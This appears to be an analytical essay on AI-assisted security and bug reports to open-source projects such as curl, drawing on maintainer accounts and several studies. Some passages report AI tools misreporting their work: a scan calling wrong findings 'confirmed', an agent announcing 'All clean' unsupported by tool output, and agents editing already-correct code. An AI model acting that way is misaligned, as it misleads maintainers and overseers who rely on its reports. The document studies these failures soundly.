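Publishing a fix can prompt another round of reports. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, an "army of AI-using researchers" gives the fixes to their models and looks for similar mistakes nearby, or for something the fix missed. This work is useful, and Stenberg noted in 2024 that some of curl's valid reports came from researchers who looked for gaps in earlier reports and fixes. But many people now search the same few lines of code at about the same time.

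Duplicates also make a confirmed rate harder to interpret. Suppose eight people report the same vulnerability, and the team confirms one report and closes the other seven as duplicates. The confirmed rate is 12.5%, although all eight reporters were right. A team that leaves duplicates out of its calculation would get 100% from the same reports.

A quiet month at one project is weak evidence about the others. curl's August was fairly quiet, but Stenberg also belongs to other security teams that kept working through July 2026, and he saw no real slowdown in their reports.

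### Figures from companies with something to sell

Companies that run bounty programmes or sell scanning tools have more data than most volunteer projects, but they have a commercial interest in what it shows.

HackerOne compared curl with Ruby, Node and Rails, which saw no similar rise in reports. The comparison implies that curl's trouble in 2025 was unusual and not the result of a general fault in bug bounties. HackerOne has a financial interest in that conclusion because it earns its money from hosting programmes like curl's, though Stenberg accepted the numbers and published them himself.

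AISLE, which sells AI code analysis, claims 29 valid findings in curl from the months before the bounty closed: 24 pull requests (proposed code changes) and five vulnerabilities that received CVEs. curl's records give this some support, since Stenberg wrote in September 2026 that most of the issues in his queue came from AISLE and that some of the queue was already known to be real. But the total doesn't include the wrong findings the tool produced. A scanner that would save a maintainer time with 29 valid findings out of 35 would be a burden with 29 out of 3,000, unless somebody filtered its output first.

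Large software makers reported unusually many vulnerability fixes in spring 2026. Stenberg's October slides list 271 in Firefox, 127 in Chrome (up from 30), at least 52 by Apple (up from 20), 167 by Microsoft and at least 450 by Oracle. These companies have less reason to exaggerate, because a long list of flaws makes their products look bad. The numbers support the view that people and tools were finding many more real vulnerabilities. They don't include the false reports these companies received, because those don't lead to published fixes.

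### What the labels can and can't capture

These rates depend on decisions that could have gone the other way. On 17 April 2026 Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for curl's next release, then changed his mind and called it just a bug, as he explained in *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. Each release has so few confirmed reports that one reversal noticeably changes the rate. curl later raised the threshold for LOW-severity vulnerabilities, which also makes borderline reports more likely to be classed as bugs, so its 11% from the November scan would probably have been higher under the rules of 2024.

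Outsiders seldom check these verdicts. One reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue, after curl refused to treat a flaw as a vulnerability. curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate, but only if the site's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. MITRE took up the dispute in February 2026 and sided with curl in June. The decision is some evidence that the team judges reports correctly, but it is only one case. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg has since invited anyone to challenge the team's ratings, which became easier when curl began to handle less serious vulnerabilities in public.

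Identifying AI reports is even harder. curl once added a question to its submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open-source software, reports that this worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting it. Stenberg then had to judge from the text. His estimate of 20% slop in 2025 therefore covers only the reports he could recognise as AI, and he suspected AI use in some of the others.

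By 2026, Stenberg thought that almost every report to curl involved AI to some degree, which left no group of purely human reports to compare with the rest. He also used "slop" more narrowly. In 2025, reports that sounded like a chatbot were usually bad, so he could use the style as a clue. Once accurate reports sounded the same, he kept the word for submissions that were wrong or misleading. This change in usage may explain part of the fall in the slop rate, but hardly most of it, because the share of reports that led to a fix also rose.

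### Why curl and Google give such different accounts

Stenberg's and Google's claims can both be true. Stenberg said that invented reports had practically gone, while Google said that most submissions were invalid. Invalid submissions can include reports of ordinary bugs, documented behaviour, duplicates and code outside the programme, as well as the reports with fake evidence that Stenberg was describing.

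curl could truthfully have issued Google's statement about its own reports. At a confirmed rate of 15–16%, about 85% of curl's reports in spring 2026 were not vulnerabilities, and a programme that exists to collect vulnerabilities might call all of those invalid. If "invalid" means that there was nothing to fix, curl's figure drops to about 42%. If it means that the reporter or their AI tool made up the evidence, the figure is close to zero.

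So Google and curl could have received very similar reports and described them in different words. Google's rejected submissions may have included many invented findings, and only a count of its reasons for rejecting them would show whether they did. The two statements are not evidence that one organisation received many fabricated reports and the other did not.

There may also be a real difference in quality, and Stenberg's preferred explanation for curl's trouble in 2025 was money. He suspected that the prospect of payment attracted people who risked almost nothing by sending a bad report. Consistent with this, submissions fell when curl stopped paying, and Google's programme offered rewards. Other evidence fits his explanation less well. Slop reached curl's unpaid inbox within two weeks, and by April unpaid reporters were sending about twice as many reports as paid ones had in 2025. Ruby,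 which HackerOne had counted among the projects that paid, saw no flood in 2025 and was on Stenberg's list of projects with better reports in 2026. Money probably affects how many people send weak claims, but it doesn't explain why claims became more accurate at so many projects in the same spring.

Stenberg says that most reports to curl come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before, often under a pseudonym. Beginners with good tools can evidently send reports worth reading, so curl having more experienced reporters than Google may not explain the difference between them.

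A single prolific reporter can still change the figures. Suppose curl receives 30 reports in a month, with 15% confirmed as vulnerabilities and 43% found to be ordinary bugs, its usual rates for 2026. Adding the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner would lower the confirmed rate to about 13% and raise the share of ordinary bugs to about 65%, even though no other reporter had changed their behavior. Similarly, a few people sending Google large batches of unchecked scanner output could produce a majority of invalid submissions by themselves.

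Google's programme also covers many separate projects, while curl's covers one tool and its library. Each additional project adds documentation that reporters can misunderstand and more code that doesn't qualify, such as examples and tests. curl had this problem on a small scale when people kept reporting problems with its website. Code size alone doesn't cause this, because the Linux kernel is far larger than curl and its reports improved at about the same time. Someone reporting to the kernel has to learn what only one project treats as a vulnerability, but someone scanning all of Google's open-source software has to learn it again for each project.

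## Studies of thousands of bug reports

Google and curl count different things, so their figures can't show whether reports made with AI are wrong more often than other reports. Liu and colleagues applied one set of definitions to 120,918 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found signs of AI in 3,000 of them. Maintainers confirmed those reports about as often as comparable reports without such signs, but gave no clear verdict on almost half of them.

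The data cover bugs of every kind. A report counts as valid if the maintainers accept that something is broken, whether or not it is a vulnerability, so these rates can't be compared with curl's confirmed rate.

### Labels for AI use and validity

The researchers started with the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of eight programming languages and kept those with 500 to 4,000 issues (tracker entries of any kind) over the period. They then picked 100 of these at random and added the Linux kernel. The upper limit stops a few huge projects from dominating the results, but it would also exclude any project that AI reports had pushed past 4,000 issues.

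Each report got one of four labels for AI use, based on what people wrote in the discussion: "AI-discovered", "AI-assisted", "suspected" if a maintainer suspected AI but nobody confirmed it, and "other" for the rest. The "other" group can include reports whose authors used AI and didn't mention it.

The validity label depends on the maintainers' replies. In March 2026, for example, a reporter told OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a check for missing keys worked backwards and that Claude had found the error. The maintainer apologised and promised a fix and a test, so the report counts as valid. A report sent in January 2026 to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, counts as invalid. It listed ten findings from an AI-powered scanner and said that a review by several agents had already cut false positives by 23.1%. One finding described an attack that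 would work if an outsider could control a certain web address, but the address was a constant in the program.

Invalid reports include duplicates and reports of bugs the project had already fixed, so some may describe real bugs. A report is labeled "uncertain" if maintainers gave no clear answer.

A language model, GLM 5.3, assigned the labels using a codebook that the researchers had developed by reading reports themselves. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then labelled everything again, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that both make. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which also used two models as labellers, warns that agreement between them "shows consistency, not correctness". But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites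 evidence that models tend to agree with people on tasks where the models agree with each other. A reply like "I'll fix it" was probably easy for both models to label, but a polite reply that commits to nothing is harder.

Random labelling errors make groups look more alike, so they could partly explain the main result, that the two groups hardly differ. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates that even the best models it tested led researchers to a wrong statistical conclusion about one time in three, mostly by missing real effects. Those models are now old, and Liu and colleagues added a second model and human checks, so their risk of a wrong conclusion is probably lower.

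### More AI, but not more reports

Reports with signs of AI made up 0.7% of all bug reports in 2024, 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, reaching 11.1% in September. The total number of reports stayed fairly stable, whereas curl's security reports multiplied. In these public trackers, people seem to have used AI mostly for reports they would have filed anyway.

Most of the 3,000 reports (2,508) were AI-assisted, and 70% of those began when somebody ran into a problem while using the software. The 396 AI-discovered reports are much more recent, with 23 from 2025 and 372 from the first nine months of 2026. About half of them came from reading source code and only 14% from ordinary use.

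### Similar validity, with many verdicts missing

Liu and colleagues compared bug reports sent to the same project in the same quarter and found no statistically significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed those with and without signs of AI. The rate for AI reports was 0.37 percentage points lower. Across all reports with a verdict, maintainers confirmed 61% of those with signs of AI and 51% of the others, but AI reports were unevenly spread across projects. Python projects, for example, received almost half of the AI reports but only a quarter of all reports.

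| Group | Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 396 | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 2,508 | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Suspected | 96 | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| Other | 117,918 | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

These rates are not adjusted for project or quarter. After adjustment, the valid rate for AI-discovered reports was 10.92 percentage points lower than for other reports, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap comes from reports that maintainers never decided. They didn't reject AI-discovered reports more often, so the lower valid rate is not good evidence that AI tools were wrong more often.

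Maintainers confirmed 101 AI-discovered reports, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. The valid share of the whole group could therefore be anywhere from 26%, if every undecided report was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. Validity is often quoted for decided reports only, which here gives 68%. That figure is a good estimate for the whole group only if the undecided reports resemble the decided ones.

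There are reasons to doubt that they do. Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got any reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict and 71 had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw that no user has encountered, especially if no human is available to answer questions. An ignored report may therefore be true but unimportant, or it may have looked too wrong to deserve an answer.

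Maintainers took actions such as testing a report, reading the code or asking for information. Within 30 days, they took an average of 0.46 more actions on an AI-assisted report than on a comparable report, and 0.93 fewer on an AI-discovered one. The counts don't measure how long the actions took, but they suggest that maintainers of a busy tracker can cope with many AI-discovered reports by ignoring them, which a security team can't safely do with its private inbox.

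The missing verdicts also make it harder to tell whether AI reports are improving. Among AI reports that received a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, which is consistent with accounts of better reports from curl and Linux. But the share without a verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The newest reports had less time to get a verdict, but that can't explain the whole increase, which persisted when the researchers left out the last quarter. If busy maintainers increasingly answered only the most convincing reports, the valid share would rise without any improvement in the reports.

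When maintainers did reject AI-discovered reports, they were about 14 percentage points more likely to say the reporter had made incorrect technical claims than when they rejected other reports. That fits the Browser-use case, where the tool read real code but misjudged who could control it.

### AI that reproduces bugs and AI that writes them up

Liu and colleagues also looked at what people had used AI for, and report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If maintainers confirm 80 reports out of 100, the odds of confirmation are 80 divided by 20, or 4. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

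For reports where AI helped to reproduce or test the problem, the odds ratio for confirmation was 2.25. If maintainers would otherwise confirm 50 of 100 reports, this implies they would confirm about 69, not 2.25 times as many. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 4.38, or about 54 to 81 reports in this example. The ratio was 1.42 for diagnosing the problem and 1.05 for writing the report. The interval for writing runs from 0.78 to 1.41, so there is no good evidence that AI's help with writing made any difference. The calculation controls for the project, the quarter, AI's role in the report, how somebody found the bug and how complete the report was.

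This doesn't prove that using AI to reproduce a bug makes a report more accurate. Nobody can reproduce a bug that doesn't exist, and reporters who try and fail may never send the report.

Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 AI-generated reproducers (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. The AI-generated sample is small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Scripts that don't work may be overrepresented among the reproducers identified as AI-generated, because people have more reason to mention where a script came from when it fails. Maintainers used 38% of the AI-generated reproducers and 27% of the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

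A report with a bad attachment can still describe a real bug. Even in reports they confirmed, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes, regardless of who wrote the report. An engineer who accepts that a bug is real still has to check the explanation before changing any code.

The researchers tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. A person reran each reproducer on the latest version, and a colleague checked that the test used the software correctly. Maintainers confirmed 37 reports and rejected two, with 14 undecided at the time of writing. Of the decided reports, 95% were valid, compared with 73% of decided fuzzing reports in the main dataset. The difference is encouraging, but the submitters were specialists, and there was no comparison group of reports that skipped the checks.

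### Merge rates before and after 2025

People with AI tools also send fixes as pull requests, which maintainers can merge into the code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from 294 popular repositories between 2023 and 2025. The study checked whether complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for mentors matched what happened in the repositories.

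Some of those complaints describe invented findings. One mentor had seen AI-generated screenshots of a user interface that didn't exist. Another described someone who opened a nonsensical AI-generated issue and then an AI-generated pull request to "fix" it. The pull request deleted large blocks of code, which broke the project. The project could refuse the pull request because its sender had no permission to merge it.

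No group of similar projects was unaffected by AI, so the researchers had nothing to compare these 294 with. They instead estimated a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nothing had changed. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and measured how far the real figures differed from the projection.

The number of pull requests in 2025 was 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week across all the repositories. The most striking change was among people who contributed to a repository only once. Maintainers merged roughly 41% of their pull requests, compared with a projected rate of roughly 50%, a relative drop of 18.18%.

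One-time contributors submitted only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, so most of the increase came from repeat contributors. The higher volume and lower merge rate together imply very roughly 50 more unmerged pull requests a week from one-time contributors across 294 repositories. That is a small burden on average, though some projects surely received far more than others.

The estimates are also not fully consistent. The merge rate fell by 3.45% for repeat contributors and 18.18% for one-time contributors, but by only 1.06% for everyone combined. Since the two groups grew at nearly the same pace, the combined fall should lie between theirs. The researchers made a separate projection for each, which may explain the mismatch, and the smaller effects are probably less precise than they look.

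To check whether pull requests departed from their earlier pattern in 2025, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no break at that date, which makes it less likely that the 2025 result was just the model's usual error.

The cut-off can't show that AI caused the change. The researchers didn't know which pull requests involved AI, and other things happened in 2025, including growth in GitHub's user base. They also chose that year partly because complaints about AI had become common by then. People were already using AI in 2023 and 2024, and curl received a report of a chatbot-invented leak in 2023. If AI was already lowering merge rates in those years, the projection would understate its effect.

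Merge rates may also be lower because maintainers have become less willing to trust strangers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to fix performance problems. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, and maintainers gave no reason for 61% of their rejections. A merged fix didn't necessarily work, either, so both acceptance and rejection are imperfect measures of a fix's quality.

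The results for issues, which include bug reports, are weaker. Afroz and colleagues had expected more issues in 2025, but found 8% fewer than projected. Projects completed a smaller share of issues. However, the January 2024 check also found breaks in the issue figures, so issues were already changing before 2025. These results therefore give little support to the idea that AI flooded public bug trackers that year.

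### What maintainers say they would do

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers for 45 to 60 minutes each and listed 11 ways to cope with AI contributions. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

The most popular options require little work from maintainers. Stricter automatic tests appealed to 73%, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite, without reviewing them. Two-thirds would make contributors show that they understand their submissions, and 63% would require them to disclose AI use. Only 48% were likely to let AI tools do a first review. One interviewee said that language models "are very poor at detecting other LLMs". Sharing triage among more people came last, at 34%, presumably because those people are hard to find.

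The survey recorded intentions but did not test whether the measures work. Many of the invitations went to people from the same 294 repositories, and those most annoyed by AI contributions may have been the most eager to answer. The interviews are better evidence of the reasoning behind the choices. One maintainer described automatically rejecting huge rewrites that nobody had approved, a rule that doesn't depend on guessing whether AI wrote them. Another closed anything that looked AI-generated, which would also reject accurate work.

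### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", so they did not have to detect AI themselves. After removing 173 accidental matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors.

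Maintainers flagged very few pull requests before mid-2025. The monthly number then rose to a peak of 342 in May 2026 and was still 335 in July, the last month covered. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and two of those, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python tool Click, accounted for about 42% of the total. The researchers treat their count as a minimum, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without using any of these words. Some of the increase may come from the word "slop" becoming fashionable.

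Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests flagged as slop, or 0.6%. The low rate doesn't show that AI-assisted code is nearly always bad, because people who call a pull request slop have already decided against it. The typical flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, and maintainers closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours.

They gave no reason in 439 cases, and in 117 the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Two other groups are more useful for judging false findings. In the first, 64 pull requests didn't fix the underlying problem. In the second, 46 either repaired a fault that never occurs in practice or added a feature nobody had discussed. Merging a repair for an imaginary fault may not break anything, but it leaves the project with extra code to maintain.

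### Undisclosed AI and private reports

Only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. People whose work maintainers call slop may be unusually secretive, so this isn't a reliable estimate for contributors in general. But of the open-source AI policies examined in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), just 48.8% require disclosure, and 46.6% give no guidance on it.

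Asking contributors to disclose AI use seems to make them more likely to do so. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compares eight mainstream scientific projects, all of which ask for disclosure, with eleven quantum-computing projects, three of which do. In 2026, 4.56% of pull requests in the typical mainstream project included a disclosure, compared with 0.43% in the typical quantum project. The two communities may also use AI to different extents, so disclosure rules may not explain the whole gap.

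Because some people hide their AI use, the 8.3% that Liu and colleagues report for the third quarter of 2026 is a minimum. Part of the rise since 2024 could also come from people becoming more open about using AI. Hidden use also weakens the comparison of validity. Suppose maintainers confirm 60% of human reports and 40% of AI reports, and that two-fifths of the "other" group secretly used AI. That group's valid rate would be 52%, so a real difference of 20 points would look like 12. People who disclose AI use may also check their reports more carefully than people who hide it, which would make AI look better than it is. I therefore read "no significant difference" as a finding about people who disclose their AI use.

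The finding also covers only public reports, not the private ones that security teams receive. Public bug reports seldom offer the chance of a bounty, and most of the AI-assisted ones came from users whose software had failed. A report from someone who asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability in curl is more like the AI-discovered reports, which came mainly from reading the code. The data include only 396 of those, and maintainers gave a verdict on 149.

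## Tests of how often AI tools report flaws that are not there

Researchers avoid the problem of missing verdicts by testing AI tools on code they already know to be vulnerable or not. They usually take a function that once had a vulnerability and its fixed version, and ask a model about each separately. If the model calls both vulnerable, its report on the fixed version is false.

In tests of this kind from 2025 and 2026, models often failed to tell the two versions apart. Coding agents asked to fix a bug that somebody had already fixed still changed the code in roughly a third to nine-tenths of runs. Scans of curl were more accurate. Most of what the tools reported was real, although curl's maintainers accepted only about one in ten of the main findings as vulnerabilities.

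### Why models flag sound code

Asking a model to find the vulnerability in a file implies that there is one. The hacking-contest prompt that CNCF passes on does this. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such wording matters by showing eight models the same code and changing only the text around it. It compared the models' verdicts under reassuring and alarming wording. Changing the task description shifted the results by 33.2% on average. Telling a model that an earlier analysis had called the code safe or vulnerable shifted them by 23.5%, and attributing the code to a prestigious or a junior developer shifted them by 18.4%.

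Alarming wording generally made the models catch more real flaws, but it raised false alarms by nearly as much, so precision hardly changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual vulnerability. This is close to inventing a finding, because the model gives a verdict first and then has to supply a reason for it. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which may have made the reasons worse.

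*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, cites a 2024 experiment in which models wrote vulnerability reports about harmless code. Asking a model to look again can also produce false alarms. In a pilot for *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), the researchers asked deepseek-chat to reconsider its verdicts in light of concerns about the code. It changed seven verdicts, and in five of those cases it wrongly flagged a patched function as vulnerable.

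Models also report false flaws because they react to familiar patterns in code. The survey describes a 2025 experiment that renamed variables and made other superficial changes without affecting what the code did, and the models' judgements shifted dramatically. A 2022 study had already found that older neural networks learned superficial patterns that tend to accompany vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues argue that language models react in the same way to `malloc` and `memcpy`, C functions that reserve and copy memory. That would explain the many reports to curl about `strcpy`, but the claim about these particular functions is inferred from the earlier work, and the survey did not measure it.

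A model may also lack information from elsewhere in the program. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined why tools raised false alarms on whole projects. The models often failed to follow the order in which code runs. One false alarm depended on two functions that can't run together in any build of the program. Tools also flagged data as dangerous after the program had made it safe, and this accounted for more than 15% of errors in seven of the twelve combinations of tool and model.

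Misreading the code they are given seems to be a smaller problem for AI tools. Liu and Gao checked 1,257 claims that deepseek-chat made while predicting the output of short Python programs. All 337 claims about the programs' structure were correct, and the few errors concerned values that appear only when the code runs, such as the number of times a loop repeats. When deepseek-chat audited C and C++ functions, its mistakes were mostly omissions and poor judgements. The mistaken reports to curl about `strcpy` fit this pattern.

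Running the code would often show whether a reported bug is real, but the evidence that this helps agents is indirect. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Among the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs that correctly left the code alone, 49% had tried to reproduce the bug before editing anything, compared with 30% of the runs that changed the code needlessly. This is a correlation, and telling agents to reproduce the bug was not enough to prevent needless changes.

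An agent's account of what it ran isn't fully reliable either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classes 45 of the unfaithful claims it collected, or 13.3%, as misreported actions, quantities or check results. One agent announced "All clean" after running Biome, a code checker, although the surviving output showed only that the check had run. This mistake would hide a problem instead of inventing one, but an engineer who receives a report that a debugger found a crash is also relying on the agent's account of what a tool found.

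The last suspected cause is that models turn weak alerts from traditional scanners into confident prose. Ding and colleagues warn about this, but Liu and Gao's main experiment partly contradicts them. Liu and Gao built an analyser that writes notes about C and C++ functions, then falsified some of the notes to report existing safety checks as missing or missing checks as present. They tested eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

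False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they often raised it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. But false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. So the models were more likely to accept a false claim that code was safe than one that it was dangerous.

However, the check was always inside the function that the model was reading. If only the calling function limits the length of an image's title, a model that sees only the copying function cannot see that limit. Liu and Gao's result is therefore encouraging for alerts that a model can check from the function it is shown, but it provides little evidence about alerts that depend on another file.

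### Vulnerable and patched versions of the same code

Tests that pair a vulnerable function with its patched version usually count a pair as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. A model that flags everything would detect every vulnerability but get no pairs right. Tossing a coin for each version would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

*From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested four language models on such pairs. The best, Mistral-Small-24B, got only 5.75% right, after seeing a few worked examples. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models usually gave both versions the same verdict. Mistral-Small-24B's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of flaws detected and always lies between them, was 5.36%, so at least one of the two was that low or lower.

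These models were fairly small and had no special training for the task, so the result is a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models and also checked their explanations. Fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and the patched version, even though patched code was scored leniently. A model could call the patched version vulnerable and still get credit if it raised a different concern or correctly analysed what the patch did.

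That leniency makes sense because a patch fixes one flaw, and the function may contain others that nobody has found. A strict test would count a correct report of one of those as a false alarm, so false-positive rates measured on patched code are probably somewhat too high.

All ten models scored substantially better at detection than at reasoning. A model can correctly call a function vulnerable but give the wrong explanation. A benchmark that scores only the verdict would count this as a success, but an engineer would have to reject the explanation and find the real flaw before fixing it. Naming the relevant class of vulnerability in the prompt generally improved the reasoning, especially in stronger models. Like a general warning, this hints that a flaw exists, but the added detail seems to direct the search more usefully.

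In Liu and Gao's pilot, deepseek-chat judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly, and 11 when it also had the analyser's facts. Turning the facts into a checklist reduced the score to five or six, because the model became more likely to call a function safe after working through it. The extra information changed how readily the model reported a flaw but did not make it much better at telling the two versions in a pair apart. Shahriar and colleagues found the same when they changed the prompt.

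### How a 5% error rate produces mostly false findings

Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false findings, because sound code is far more common than flawed code. For example, a program might have 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. A tool that catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions would produce 8 true findings and about 50 false ones, so its precision would be about 14%.

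Writing this as odds makes it easier to see what would help. Before the scan, the odds that a given function is flawed are 1 to 99. A finding multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, or 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. That gives odds of 16 to 99, the same 14% probability as before.

If the tool caught every flaw, the multiplier would rise only to 20 and precision to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the multiplier to 80 and precision to 45%. A developer who wants to spare maintainers false reports should therefore reduce false alarms before trying to catch the flaws the tool still misses.

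Suppose someone then tries to reproduce every finding before reporting it, and 90% of the true findings and 2% of the false ones pass. The check loses nearly one true finding, leaving about 7.2 true findings and one false one, so precision rises to about 88%. It multiplies the odds that a finding is true by another factor of 45 (0.90 / 0.02).

These rates are made up, and the 2% may be too low. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected almost a quarter of AI-generated reproducers. If 20% of the false findings passed, perhaps because the scripts attacked a copy of the code instead of the real program, about ten of them would remain and precision would be only 42%.

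The share of flawed code also affects how a test result translates to real use. In a test on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, half the functions are vulnerable, so the same tool would have a precision of 94%. In a real program, precision would also fall as the code improved. If maintainers fixed the 8 flaws and then used a different tool with the same error rates, it would find 1.6 of the remaining 2 on average and report about 50 false ones, for a precision of about 3%.

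### Scans that curl's maintainers judged

curl has had a lot of scanning. By May 2026, AI-powered tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, on top of years of fuzzing and traditional analysis. Then somebody with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first released only to selected organisations, ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code.

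The resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that the security team spent hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

Stenberg was amused that the AI had called its own findings confirmed. According to the report's methodology note, the scan had verified each candidate finding by inspecting the source code again before recording it. A second inspection wouldn't reveal that the maintainers knew about a limitation and had decided to document it.

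The report was wrong about four of its five vulnerabilities, but it also described about twenty problems that it classed as ordinary bugs, and barely any of those were false.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry instead attributed the result to curl's robust security. The base-rate calculation partly supports their view, because even an excellent tool will find few vulnerabilities in code that several other tools have already searched. Separating the two explanations would require running Mythos and the older tools on the same code, preferably code that nobody had scanned before.

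In June 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* writes that this produced 22 issues, one of which the team treated as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were unclear documentation, bugs and "a few false positives". The issues varied in severity, and the engineer may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities, so the other 21 cannot all be counted as false reports.

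| Scan of curl | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | False or not a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, listed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mythos, listed as bugs | about 20 | none reported | nearly all | "barely any" |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI | 22 | 1 | no count | "a few" |
| OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the four OSS Scanner findings in the last column, three were not bugs and one had the issue backwards. The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if every real problem counts.

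Anthropic's e-mail rated one of the 45 findings MEDIUM and the rest LOW, and curl's maintainers lowered the MEDIUM one to LOW. The e-mail also included 23 findings that Anthropic had classed as ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* includes no verdict on these because the maintainers had not yet analysed them.

The November list understates what the scanner can do, and one serious finding can justify reading many trivial ones. Two months earlier, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, the HIGH-severity flaw that led curl to bring its October release forward. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed and, under difficult conditions, run the attacker's code. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, and Stenberg highly recommended the report and its reproducer.

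AI developers' own validation figures are harder to use. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, but they don't say how many candidates turned out to be wrong. AISLE's count for curl also omits this number.

According to *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's own company develops, detected all 31 defects planted in 25 pull requests and reported nothing that needed action in five sound ones. The defects were violations of projects' rules, not necessarily vulnerabilities. With only five sound pull requests, a checker that wrongly flagged a third of sound changes would still clear all five about 13% of the time.

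### Agents that try to fix a bug that isn't there

An engineer should close a bug report if the bug no longer exists. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents do the same, using 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of Python coding tasks. They applied the correct fix to each project and then gave the agent the original report. The agent could add tests or documentation, but any change to the program itself counted as a failure.

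Across five models, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases when they had a working setup for running the code and the project's history showed the fix as the most recent change. They did worse without the history and the ready-made setup.

The researchers also varied the instructions. This table shows how often two of the models changed code that was already correct:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
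|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes if it is absent | 19.5% | 11.5% |

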